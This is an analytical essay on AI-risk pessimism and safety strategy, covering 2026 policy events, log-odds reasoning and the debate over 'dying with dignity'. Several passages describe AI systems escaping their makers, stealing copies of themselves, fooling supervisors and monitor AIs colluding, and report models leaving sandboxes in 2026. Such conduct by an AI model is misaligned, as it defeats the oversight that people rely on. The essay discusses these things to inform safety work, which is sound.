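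It may still be a useful first step, because outside evaluators who can see what a company is training would help enforce a stricter rule later. Amodei also wants federal law to include speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their proposal is closer to MIRI's demand, though it would presumably still permit systems smarter than any person.

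### What governments did

A real halt needs governments, and Donald Trump rejected even the slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said in September, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei had given them some grounds for this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

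Even so, the two governments agreed later that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Chinese officials called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but advancing AI isn't what MIRI has in mind. Before a trip to China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks in Shenzhen would aim to share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, as reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

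MIRI is more hopeful about China than many American politicians are. In 2026 it published a memo that traces Chinese statements in favour of international coordination back to at least 2017. Such statements are easy to make, but they make it harder to assume that China would refuse any treaty.

Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee check the controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explained that the accord is voluntary and sets no common testing method. The signatories accepted that the measures could later become law, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The vice president said on that occasion that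 the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Lotz wrote that by the end of November the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing. None of the measures so far forbids building superintelligence.

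### Which of this the pessimists expected

Yudkowsky attached no dates or probabilities to his political expectations in 2021, so comparing them with events involves some judgment.

| Event in 2026 | What the pessimists had said | Expected? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training after its own models misbehave | Many developers would be eager to press on, and humanity responds badly to shocks | No |
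| Anthropic delays its next model | Anthropic might hold back, but others wouldn't | Yes |
| Rival chief executives endorse slower progress | Some leaders would rather coordinate than destroy the world | Partly |
| Trump refuses to slow down | Officials would want to build AI first and win | Yes |
| Companies sign a voluntary accord | Public alarm wouldn't produce the policy its authors wanted | Yes |
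| The US and China agree to a dialogue | Getting rival powers to see the danger might not be possible in real life | No, though the talks bind nobody |

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about governments. He had imagined officials using fear of AI as a reason to win the race, and Trump's words are very close to that, although Trump was dismissing other people's fear more than exploiting it.

The clearest failure is the claim, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thought this far too sweeping and found it implausible that society would sleepwalk into superintelligence. The companies' reaction to the incidents of 2026 supports his view. But it's much easier for a company to pause its own training for a few weeks than for rival governments to give up a technology they both want. Anthropic's six-week pause was also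 only half as long as the three-month delay that Yudkowsky found unimpressive in 2021.

These events should make a lasting halt look somewhat more likely than it did in 2021, mainly because people with a lot to lose have begun to argue for limits. The effect on an extreme estimate is still small. Someone who puts p(doom) at 99 percent without a lasting halt, and who raises the chance of a halt from 2 to 4 percent, would lower their overall p(doom) from about 97 percent to 95.

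## The view that safety work should aim at the worlds where the pessimist is wrong

Unlike a lasting halt, technical safety work offers little hope if the pessimists are right about AI, because on their model hardly any of it would succeed. Someone who finds the model convincing, but whose skills are in machine learning, could still choose projects that would be useful if the model is wrong. The argument for doing so goes like this:

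1. If the model is right, no available project raises the chance of survival by much.
2. If the model is wrong, survival may be a close call, and ordinary effort could decide it.
3. A project's value therefore comes mostly from what it would achieve if the model is wrong.
4. So people should choose their work as if the model were wrong, while still believing that it is probably right.

A commenter briefly made this case under Yudkowsky's 2022 April Fools' post, which proposed "death with dignity" as a strategy. The post described the chance of survival as a curve that rises with progress on alignment, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The commenter thought it made sense to pursue actions that would succeed if your model is wrong and humanity is nearer the middle, because the chance of survival is easier to raise there.

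Optimists use the same reasoning in the other direction. In an essay on worst-case assumptions, one alignment researcher observed that many prominent colleagues put p(doom) well below 50 percent but concentrate on scenarios worse than they expect, because those are the ones where help would matter. By the same logic, he wrote, people who put it above 50 percent should work on scenarios better than they expect.

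Even if the remaining hope lies in worlds where the pessimist is wrong, that supports aiming safety work at them only if the outcome is still open in a good share of them and effort there matters enough to make up for how unlikely they are. Suppose all of a pessimist's hope comes from the chance that ordinary training makes AI safe without anybody trying very hard. That hope depends entirely on the pessimist being wrong, but extra work would add nothing to it, since people in those worlds would survive anyway.

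The argument also depends on the claim that nothing helps much if the model is right, which is false if political work could bring about a lasting halt. It is therefore more useful for choosing between two technical projects than for choosing between a technical project and a treaty.

The commenter also noted that Yudkowsky's post suggested judging projects by how much they add to the log odds of survival. On that scale, a small gain in probability at the bottom of the curve counts for as much as a large one near the middle, so there is no reason to look for worlds near the middle. But a reply in the same discussion conceded that the long-run goal is to maximise the probability itself, with log odds as a guide for early moves when the chances are very low. Anyone who wants people to survive should presumably agree, and then the argument for looking for worlds near the middle still applies.

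### Working back from a surprise

Akash and Thomas, in *Possible miracles*, turned the idea into a procedure. You suppose that humanity has won, ask how it happened, and list the surprises that could explain it. For each surprise, you work back to projects that would make it more likely or help people notice it in time. Akash, who wrote the first version of the list, found many of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling and spent much of his time thinking about ways humanity could fail. He had doubts about the word "miracle", partly because it encourages people to wait and hope.

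The list has 19 entries, which the two wrote when the field had fewer than 300 researchers.

| Kind of surprise | Entries on the list |
|---|---|
| New research ideas | A gifted newcomer sees what everyone else missed; good mentoring produces original researchers; earlier work makes new ideas easier to find; the field becomes less strange and attracts people who think differently |
| Alignment is easier than expected | Language models are easier to align than the agents of older theory, or help with the research; something safer replaces deep learning; training doesn't favour deception; an AI with roughly human values tries to find out what people want; the insides of AI systems become easier to read; good behaviour survives a sudden jump in ability; researchers can study failures in a secure sandbox; progress is slow enough to learn from advanced systems; existing tools are good enough |
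| More time than expected | AI companies coordinate; safety researchers and AI developers talk more; companies receive specific advice they can follow; computing power becomes a bottleneck; deep learning doesn't lead to AGI |
| Other | Scientists copy human brains into computers and run alignment researchers at 1,000 times normal speed |

In one worked example, Akash and Thomas thought that many leaders of top AI laboratories took the danger seriously but didn't know what to do about it. The surprise would be that somebody gives these leaders specific recommendations and they follow them. Working backward from that surprise, Akash and Thomas arrived at evaluation tools that a system has to pass before its release, and benchmarks with a minimum score. Akash admitted that such tests might not hold up against a sufficiently intelligent system, but they could still give researchers more time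 and help them decide which problems to work on first.

Another example is that leaders in alignment and leaders in AI development often like and respect each other, so more conversation between them might shift effort towards safety. Akash knew of few well-designed meetings between the two groups, and he couldn't find a single introduction that made the case for AI risk rigorously from start to finish. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was long and predated the deep learning boom, and Yudkowsky's list of reasons for doom left many ideas unexplained. If the people running the laboratories had never seen a good version of the argument, organising a meeting or writing a better introduction might change what they did. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was a later attempt at such an introduction, though for the public.

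Neither example requires the pessimists to be wrong about how AI works, and neither does a newcomer's breakthrough. Slower chips wouldn't refute anything central to Yudkowsky's model. The nine entries about easier alignment mostly do contradict it. So the procedure produces projects for many kinds of hope, including hope that depends on luck, and a pessimist who wanted to aim only at worlds where the model is wrong would have to drop about half the list.

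It also doesn't indicate which surprise is most likely. Akash and Thomas encouraged readers to make their own lists, and a pessimist would presumably work on whichever surprise looked both possible and neglected.

### Survival without competence

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later went to work at Anthropic, has described in more detail what surviving might look like, calling it "success without dignity" in reply to Yudkowsky's slogan. He thought humanity had a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem didn't grow, gain influence, or discover anything very surprising. Karnofsky's own view of the future therefore includes this kind of survival, while someone nearly certain of doom would expect it only if their model were wrong.

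In the story, companies build AI of roughly human ability by training it to predict a huge amount of human writing and then using a much smaller amount of reinforcement learning, in which people reward the behaviour they like. Predicting this writing teaches the AI many human concepts, including the ordinary idea of doing what its supervisor hopes it will do and the idea of fooling the supervisor. Reliably fooling people is hard for a system that is no cleverer than they are, even if they only audit it in basic ways, so a little reinforcement might be enough to get it to do what the supervisor hopes.

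The companies also take some fairly obvious precautions:

- They train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and people investigate a random sample of the arguments in depth.
- They pay testers to provoke bad behaviour and then train it away, perhaps mainly because they fear lawsuits.
- They find a way to train on a model's internal states that penalises dishonesty well enough for systems at this level.

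Karnofsky listed plenty of ways these could fail. His point was that none of them needs a new breakthrough.

If safe AI is this easy to build, it will soon greatly outnumber dangerous AI, and companies can use it to work on the rest of the problem. It might find an alignment method that also works for much stronger systems. It might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments set up strict monitoring, or become so good at fixing security holes that people can contain even very capable AI. Any of these could keep dangerous systems rare.

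Karnofsky said that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" up close, and he expected society's handling of AI to look that way too. He compared it to a bed net with gaping holes. Someone sleeping under such a net may still not get malaria.

Pessimists object that AI may quickly surpass human ability before anyone can use human-level AI, that even human-level AI may have dangerous ambitions, and that a few hostile systems may be able to defeat many friendly ones. Karnofsky gave each objection a less than 50 percent chance of being right. But if each had a 40 percent chance, independently of the others, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one was right. One might not be enough to kill everyone, and he claimed only that survival had a better than 10 percent chance, so his estimates are consistent with that claim, but also with a high p(doom).

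The story has held up only in part. Karnofsky liked that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, but he guessed that this would change for the worse, and developers have since come to rely on it far more. An October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, has a chapter on whether reinforcement learning will "make everything worse" and another called "Holden sees less dignity but has more hope". According to Wiblin's summary of the conversation, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds of things going well even if people remain reckless, while saying that they were taking far more risk than they should. He was working for a company that builds these systems, which is a reason for some caution about his optimism, though he had held a version of it for years.

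Karnofsky's view favours different work from Yudkowsky's. He wrote that someone who thinks only a miracle can save us will want to buy time and find unusually brilliant people. He thought every bit of alignment research, monitoring and security helped, and that the field also needed people who communicate well, know current AI systems and have a good reputation with regulators. He suspected, though he disliked saying so, that the hope for a miracle partly suits people who would rather do pure research than deal with public relations.

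By 2025 Karnofsky could point to more specific jobs at AI companies. Researchers could study models that actually show dangerous traits instead of reasoning about hypothetical ones, as they had to earlier. Engineers could protect models from sabotage and hidden backdoors, or monitor their use without invading privacy. He argued that a company can make such measures cheap enough that its competitors will adopt them too. If the pessimists are wrong, that imitation might matter more than any single discovery.

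### Which error makes which work useful

In Karnofsky's story, the pessimists are wrong about several things at once. When choosing which safety work to do, it helps to look at these errors separately, and the three questions Kraus considers unsettled are a convenient way to divide them.

| What the pessimists are wrong about | What the world looks like | Work that pays |
|---|---|---|
| How hard alignment is | The methods that make today's AI behave keep working on stronger systems, as long as people keep improving them | Better training, tests in unfamiliar situations, AI help with alignment research |
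| Whether a misaligned AI would win | Some systems have bad aims, but people or other AIs catch and stop them | Monitoring, protection against theft of models, security at biology laboratories |
| What happens before superhuman AI | Visible accidents and gradual progress give people time to react | Laws and agencies that are ready for a warning, safety methods that people carry from one generation of AI to the next |

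Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim that alignment is extremely hard by comparing it with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Kraus replies that analogies can also make alignment look easier. Nuclear weapons developed out of lethal explosives, while superintelligence is so far developing mostly out of fairly harmless chat assistants. Evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares also use as a comparison, had no engineer who could stop the process, try some clever test cases and make changes. If these differences matter, unglamorous improvements to training could decide whether AI ends up safe.

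Even then, a difficult problem would remain. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith rejects the book's step from "AI will have strange, alien motivations" to "everyone dies", but he still thinks strange motivations are a handicap, because people will find it harder to predict how an AI will apply them in a new situation. Developers would have to make sure that an AI which isn't faking its good behaviour also behaves safely in circumstances its training didn't cover, and they would have to get this right the first time it matters. So testing AI far outside its usual conditions is useful even to someone who rejects the pessimists' main argument.

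Kraus considers AI help with alignment research perhaps the best reason for optimism. This help requires a system clever enough to have useful ideas and safe enough to use, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there will be one. They also claim that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are correct, so even a brilliant suggestion would be useless. Kraus finds this second claim bold, and researchers can at least work on the problem it describes. If the pessimists have underestimated how well people can check an AI's ideas, better ways of checking them are worth developing before companies hand most of their safety research to AI systems.

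If alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, people could still survive if a misaligned AI failed to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its makers and starts a pandemic on its way to conquering the world. Kraus uses the story to list points where people could have stopped it. Researchers could have intervened when Sable began thinking in a language they couldn't follow. Its makers could have prevented it from stealing a copy of itself, and biology laboratories could have tightened their security. Cheap language models could also read a stronger system's memory, messages and posts for signs of malice.

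These defences would help most against AI that is only moderately superhuman, which might still need slow experiments to invent new weapons. They might fail if the monitoring AI sides with the AI it monitors, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment may be enough to prevent widespread collusion. Whoever is right, much basic security work remains, since OpenAI's models got out of their sandboxes more than once in 2026.

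Kraus also doesn't believe the story's account of governments. In the story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's advanced cyberattacks, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus expects people to become more alert as AI takes jobs, runs scams or helps terrorists make biological weapons. But an alarmed government with no plan may do something useless. If he is right, the work that helps is dull preparation beforehand, such as drafting rules, hiring people who understand the technology and agreeing on what would count as a warning.

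Some of that preparation would also help if the pessimists are right about alignment and wrong only about politics, because a government that can respond to a warning is closer to being able to enforce a halt. Better training methods would not help in that case, because they work only if lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on those lessons to judging from tests on Earth whether a spacecraft will survive near Mars.

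So no single project covers all three errors. Someone improving feedback during training is betting that alignment is tractable, while a security engineer doesn't need to make that bet. A plan that works only if the pessimist has made several errors at once applies to far fewer worlds, and some people reject this whole way of choosing projects for that reason.

### Acting on an assumption without believing it

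Planning for worlds you think unlikely can look like self-deception. In discussions of Yudkowsky's post, people worried about "comfortable improbabilities", assumptions that someone adopts because they make the problem feel solvable. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that you can make such an assumption about once, and thought that after a few of them you are living in a fantasy world.

You can consistently act on an assumption you think is false. A doctor may think a patient probably has an untreatable disease and still treat them for a less likely, curable one. The treatment makes sense because it could cure the patient if the main diagnosis is wrong, and the doctor can still honestly say that the untreatable disease is more likely. Akash did much the same with his list. He thought any AI powerful enough to help with alignment would probably be too powerful to align, but he included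 the opposite possibility because it would matter so much.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, by Ladish, draws a comparison with the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for the few draws that could still win the game, called outs, and plays to be ready for them, knowing that they will probably lose. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a less depressing name.

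He also distinguished comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right in any plan that works. If every route to survival requires people to find out what an AI is trying to do, working on that is reasonable even if the rest of the plan looks unlikely to succeed. But someone who assumes that all AI companies will become trustworthy because the alternative is too gloomy has only made themselves feel better.

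Several readers of Ladish's essay thought the comparison failed because card players can work out which draws, or "outs", would save them, and nobody can do that for AI. One of them added that if one of your outs is that the next few turns will be less devastating than you fear, as in worlds where the pessimist's model is wrong, then almost any desperate play will do worse than ordinary sensible play.

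Sabotage or a reckless political gamble would do the most harm in the worlds where the pessimist is wrong, and those are the worlds the pessimist claims to be planning for. Someone certain of doom may feel that such acts do no harm, since everybody is going to die anyway. But anybody who accepts this view has a strong reason to stay honest and cooperative, and to avoid clever schemes that could backfire.

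It is harder for an organisation than for one person to keep an assumption separate from a belief. Suppose the founders of a research group give a 10 percent chance that today's safety methods will carry over to superhuman AI, and decide to work on those methods for the reasons above. People who think the idea is hopeless don't apply for jobs there. The group states the assumption in the first paragraph of its early papers, later moves it to a footnote, and eventually leaves it out because all its readers know it. Funders ask whether the methods have improved, and they have. After five years the typical employee might give the assumption a 60 percent chance, although nobody has found any evidence for it and nobody has lied.

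This does the most damage when a company uses the group's results to decide whether to build or release something. A researcher can choose a topic based on an unlikely assumption, because if it is false they have mostly wasted their own time, but a company that releases a superhuman AI on the same assumption is risking everyone's life. The company needs an overall estimate that includes the chance that its tests are uninformative. Good safety results may also make AI easier to sell and a halt harder to argue for, which would do harm in the worlds where the pessimists are right about alignment.

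Even a researcher who wrote about worst-case assumptions admitted that he had been confusing two reasons for making them until the day before he wrote. A misaligned AI would search for any gap in people's defences, so closing most of the gaps achieves little. But the process that trains an AI isn't searching for ways to kill anyone, so making dangerous outcomes less common there is real progress. He recommended saying openly which reason you have. A research group could do something similar by writing down at the start how likely it thinks its central assumption is, and asking its staff again every year. If the estimate rises while the evidence stays the same, the group has probably started to believe the assumption.

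## The view that one should prepare for any error and bet on none

Yudkowsky agrees that his hope lies in being wrong, but he thinks it's a mistake to pick one possible error and plan around it, because he can't tell which of his beliefs, if any, will turn out false. He advises working on the problem as it looks and being well prepared if a surprise comes. In the 2021 chat-room discussion, he called this "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline".

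Seven months later he built his April Fools' post around the phrase. He begins by saying that survival is unattainable and suggests that people instead help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers argued about how much of this he meant. A commenter who had checked with Yudkowsky and Soares replied that the only jokes were the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and a closing answer in which Yudkowsky pretends the whole post is a joke. Ladish also pointed doubters to *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a collection of quotations from earlier conversations in which Yudkowsky uses the idea.

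Yudkowsky uses "dignity" to mean competence, even when it probably won't be enough. One of the quotations is about keeping some situations out of an AI's training to test whether its good behaviour carries over to them. He thinks it is undignified for developers to use up those situations in training, worse to see bad behaviour in them and go ahead anyway, and worse still never to have thought of keeping any back. On his model, even a careful developer builds something that kills everyone. But if alignment is easier than he thinks, a careful developer might succeed where a careless one wouldn't.

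### One convenient assumption leads to another

The post answers the argument for planning around an error. An imaginary questioner has a scheme for saving the world that almost certainly won't work, and asks whether they should act as though it will, since everybody dies anyway if it fails. Yudkowsky says no, partly because people who make one such assumption go on to make more. When they meet another discouraging fact, they tell themselves they are doomed if it's true, so they assume it's false too. After a few rounds they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist.

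Suppose a pessimist holds several beliefs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that two particular beliefs are both wrong is 1 percent. A plan that needs both to be wrong, and would then succeed half the time, has a 0.5 percent chance of success. It feels like an even bet to someone who has lost track of the assumptions behind it.

| Number of beliefs | Chance that all are wrong | Chance that at least one is wrong |
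|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The right-hand column shows the arithmetic behind the case for general preparation. As the list of beliefs grows, an asset that would help whichever one turned out to be wrong becomes more likely to be useful, while a plan that works only if all of them are wrong soon has almost no chance of success.

The chance that a plan relying on several errors will work depends heavily on whether those errors are independent. If one belief has a 10 percent chance of being false, and finding it false would raise the chance that the next is false to 50 percent, there is a 5 percent chance that both are false. Karnofsky's story of survival requires pessimists to be wrong about several things, but those errors might have a common cause. Yudkowsky's warning applies most strongly to unrelated assumptions, such as a shortage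 of chips and AI companies suddenly becoming sensible.

Yudkowsky says that if expected value ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, you could do it only once. Arithmetically, a careful person could make two such assumptions, provided they kept multiplying the probabilities and still liked the answer. But Yudkowsky objects that people don't keep track of their assumptions and usually don't notice making them. A crude rule may therefore protect them better than an exact one.

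He also thinks people overrate their schemes even when the assumptions hold. In a field this new and hostile, he gives perhaps a 50 percent chance to a scheme that seems to him certain to work, and no chance to one that seems 40 percent likely to work. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all research, since hardly any of it looks more than 40 percent likely to work at the start. A milder discount is easier to defend. If schemes succeed half as often as their inventors expect, the two-assumption plan's chance of success drops from 0.5 to 0.25 percent.

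His remaining reason is that some helpful surprise is much more likely than the particular one somebody has been hoping for. He expects it to benefit the people who kept looking at the real situation, because they will notice when it changes.

### Why he counts in log odds

Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chances would "only take them from 0% to 0%", which makes it hard to stay motivated. He therefore measures dignity in bits of log odds, so a project that doubles the odds of survival earns one point, however small those odds are.

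If the chance of survival starts at 0.1 percent and ten projects each double the odds, the first adds about a tenth of a percentage point. The tenth raises the chance from about 34 to 51 percent, but only because the other nine came before it. Judged by percentage points, the first project looks like a waste of time, and the people working on it might quit or look for a more exciting scheme.

A reader of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* offered another defence of the score. When two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at roughly zero, people may still be able to tell which is saner. If they can judge dignity more finely than tiny probabilities, their sense of dignity will help them choose.

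Maximising the log odds of survival as an ultimate goal can mean choosing a lower chance of survival, as a commenter on the April Fools' post pointed out. Suppose the choice is between a certain 0.5 percent chance of survival and a coin flip that leaves either 0.1 or 1 percent. The coin flip gives 0.55 percent on average, so anyone who wants people to live should take it. But its average log odds are worse, at about −8.3 bits against −7.6, so someone who really maximised log odds would refuse it. They might even avoid learning facts that could move the estimate a long way in either direction.

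A reply compared the score to how a gambler manages money. Someone who expects many more bets shouldn't accept a 51 percent chance of doubling their money against a 49 percent chance of losing it all, because bankruptcy would prevent them from making the later bets. Scoring by log odds discourages such early gambles, though the probability of survival is still what matters in the long run. The objector was only partly satisfied, since anyone who expects to keep gaining log odds should already have raised their estimate. But they accepted the score as a useful rule of thumb, which is enough.

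### What general preparation consists of

Yudkowsky was most specific about teams. In 2021 he had a few ideas for machine-learning experiments. He called them stupid but wanted to try them in large, closed projects staffed by trustworthy people, which he didn't think existed. Since people would plausibly need such projects to exploit any miracle, he wanted to create them in advance. For example, he would have liked to work with five particular people at Anthropic, isolated from the rest of the company. Some participants thought this sounded feasible, since more money could buy computing power and five suitable people didn't seem impossible to find.

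He also saw secrecy as a way to preserve the years left before AGI, which he described as a common resource that researchers use up to gain status. Keeping a result internal uses little of it. Announcing the result uses more, and publishing the method, the code and finally the trained model uses more still, while each step brings the researcher more prestige. He wished companies would pay and promote people who chose not to publish. He also wanted them to limit who knew what internally, because a secret shared by 150 employees would eventually leak in casual conversation. Companies would have to start early, because nearly everything a rival needed would already be public by the time AGI was obviously months away.

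Trust between developers was another asset. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky added a preface to the discussion urging anyone who would rather cooperate than destroy the world to join forces with whoever was in the lead, if that person seemed to feel the same. He told them not to be too picky, and said an extra year was worth having even if less careful groups then ended the world.

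The April Fools' post also recommends public honesty. Yudkowsky thinks that in worlds where people survive, it is partly because they talked openly about the danger, even though some listeners may have panicked. An imaginary questioner suggests telling everyone that things are fine, to keep them calm and the donations coming. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate, even with each other. When a real hope appeared, they would have to persuade everybody they had deceived to act on it quickly. He also advises against running through the streets wailing, because it makes belief in doom look foolish.

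One of his readers said that electing a president who thinks clearly about AI wouldn't solve anything, but would make the government more likely to act on a warning like the letter Einstein sent Roosevelt about atomic weapons. Another proposed research on teaching people what AI systems have learned. Top chess players have already improved by studying with computers. Doctors could learn from systems that read X-rays, and the same methods might help people see where a more dangerous system was going wrong.

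Yudkowsky doesn't count all work done while waiting for a miracle as preparation. In a 2021 discussion, one participant proposed using AI only for well-defined tasks and having people approve each action only once they understood why it was good. The participant knew this wouldn't work for superintelligence but hoped it would give people more time to study weaker systems. Yudkowsky classed the proposal as a way of having fun with AI while waiting for a miracle, because he thought an AI that people could check this thoroughly wouldn't be powerful enough to save the world.

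### Desperate measures

Much of the April Fools' post argues that expecting everyone to die soon is no reason to abandon ordinary ethics. Yudkowsky thinks most desperate schemes come from people who dismiss objections by saying we're all doomed anyway, which tends to produce bad schemes. These schemes take money and attention from people who might have been able to use a real surprise.

He compares them to robbing a bank to help the poor. People who are good at thinking about consequences quickly notice the chance of arrest, the harm to banking and the damage to their cause. Others count only the money that reaches the poor, and he advises them to stop calculating and follow their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

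A commenter proposed returning to plans people had rejected as too risky, arguing that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky replied that he preferred long shots that don't "take out the timelines that still had hope in them" when they fail. For example, he was willing to start on human enhancement, though he doubted there was time for it to work.

The same commenter wanted AI developers to form a cartel and the world to halt its chip supply chains, so that alignment researchers would have more time to get lucky. Yudkowsky asked what chance this had of working, and the commenter admitted it was low. The commenter then imagined one researcher controlling an electrode in another's pleasure centres, with free access to methamphetamine and LSD, to see how much more research they could produce. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die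 anyway. He told the commenter to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a miracle.

This is a good argument against the electrode. It's a weaker reason to dismiss the cartel or the chips, which may look hopeless but don't require anyone to do anything terrible. It's easier to be wrong about whether a plan is hopeless than about whether it's wicked. Three years later, Yudkowsky himself was asking for a treaty that would monitor chips and shut down dangerous research.

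The commenter also held that people should break moral rules to raise the chance of survival by even 1 in 100,000. Others replied that nobody can estimate such small effects, and that people often get the direction wrong. For example, if the chance of survival is 3 percent, an act with a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying that chance lowers it by 3 in 100,000, three times the intended gain.

### Playing to your outs

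Ladish accepted nearly all of this but objected to the name. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he says an online search for "dying with dignity" brings up results about terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. He would rather people thought of a losing card player looking for outs, the draws that could still save the game. He added in the comments that a leading alignment researcher had told him Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt the researcher's own motivation.

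Ladish said he didn't know of any outs, and was working on things that an out might require while hoping somebody would find one. In practice that is very close to general preparation. He wasn't recommending that people pick a winning draw and arrange everything around it, though the comparison with cards suggests doing so.

His critics thought other people would take the slogan more literally. One insisted that people never know all their outs, so those who play to the ones they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed, while feeling sensible. Another pictured a hundred people following the advice without shared leadership. One might keep research secret to give a small team more time while another published everything to attract new talent, and each would undo some of the other's work.

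The card player goes further, objecting that ordinary sensible play is best when your hope of winning is that your forecast is mistaken. Suppose you expect your opponent to finish you off next turn, and you could stake everything on an attack that works one time in fifty. The attack is your best option if your forecast is right, but if your opponent can't finish you off, it wrecks your position in a game that patient play might have won. The more of your hope comes from the forecast being wrong, the worse the attack looks. Another of Ladish's readers compared this to programming, where someone who doesn't know where the bugs are can still tidy up the code.

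The slogan also doesn't account for the harm that sacrifices do. In a card game, the narrowest win beats any loss, so a player will sacrifice anything for a small chance of winning. Real sacrifices still hurt if the plan fails, and one critic pointed out that a sacrifice worth making for a 2 percent improvement in survival may be far too large for a 0.02 percent improvement.

Ladish answered that he worried more about how few people were trying to make good plans than about the few who might make dangerous ones. A critic replied that it's much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem, so a few people with dangerous plans could be enough. Ladish said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example isn't very comforting, since the cult killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

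Some readers wanted to keep both phrases. One had needed a period of mourning to accept how bad things looked, but didn't want to mourn while doing everyday work. Another preferred Yudkowsky's version because it makes people face the danger early. If survival depends on using a surprise in the last months before superhuman AI, this reader didn't want the key people to be panicking for the first time.

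### General preparation is also a bet

No asset helps under every error, and secrecy is the clearest example. Secret research would be extremely valuable if Yudkowsky is wrong because a small team could align AI given two quiet years. But if he is wrong because alignment is ordinary engineering that thousands of people can improve bit by bit, secrecy would keep most of them from helping.

| Asset | An error under which it helps | An error under which it gets in the way |
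|---|---|---|
| Secret research | A small team can solve alignment if rivals stay behind | Alignment needs many people who share their results |
| More time | Alignment is solvable but slow | The careful company now in front would have succeeded, and a careless one overtakes it |
| Frank public warnings | Governments are willing to stop the race | Officials believe the warnings and race harder |
| Good relations with the leading company | The company will hold back when it matters | A halt was possible, and the company uses its good name to argue against it |

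Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten possible errors, each with a 1 percent chance of being real, and that at most one can be real. A project designed for one of them raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points if that error is real, so it adds 0.2 points overall. A general asset that raises the chance by only 3 points under each error adds 0.3 points, which makes it the better choice. But if the asset helps under six errors and does equal harm under the other four, it adds only 0.06 points, much less than the narrow project.

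The assets can also conflict. Yudkowsky wants both secret research and frank public discussion. His best answer is presumably that people should be open about the danger and quiet about results that bring AGI closer. This works for some facts, but a convincing demonstration that an AI is dangerous may reveal a good deal about how to build a capable one.

A deeper difficulty with "doing better on the mainline" is that pessimists use their own model to judge what counts as better. Yudkowsky dismissed the plan to study weak, closely supervised systems because he believed the lessons wouldn't carry over to strong ones. If he's wrong about that, the work he called fun was some of the best preparation available. Somebody who expects to be saved by an error in their model can't rely completely on that model to judge which work is pointless. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he has no other model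 to use, and that honesty and a good reputation look valuable on almost any view of AI.

This view has had one small test. When MIRI turned to politics in 2023, its years of speaking plainly in public were probably more useful than a closed research team would have been, even though Yudkowsky had described such a team in more detail than any other asset. A different surprise, such as a technical breakthrough, might have vindicated him.

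### Whether a list of errors and general preparation conflict

People who list specific errors, as Akash and Thomas did in their collection of possible miracles, can say that general preparation depends on an unstated list of the same kind. For example, nobody can judge whether secrecy does more good than harm without asking which surprises it would help with and how likely they are. An explicit list also gives people something to watch for and makes it easier to see when a bet has failed. Researchers who bet on reading the insides of AI systems can check after five years whether anyone reads them better. It's harder to tell whether five years of staying ready were wasted.

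Yudkowsky's side can answer that the most important error probably won't be on anybody's list. Pessimists who could describe exactly where their own model fails would already have corrected it. The errors people list are the ones they find easy to imagine, and after a few years of work they may start to believe in them. A prepared group with time, money and a reputation for honesty could still respond to something nobody had thought of.

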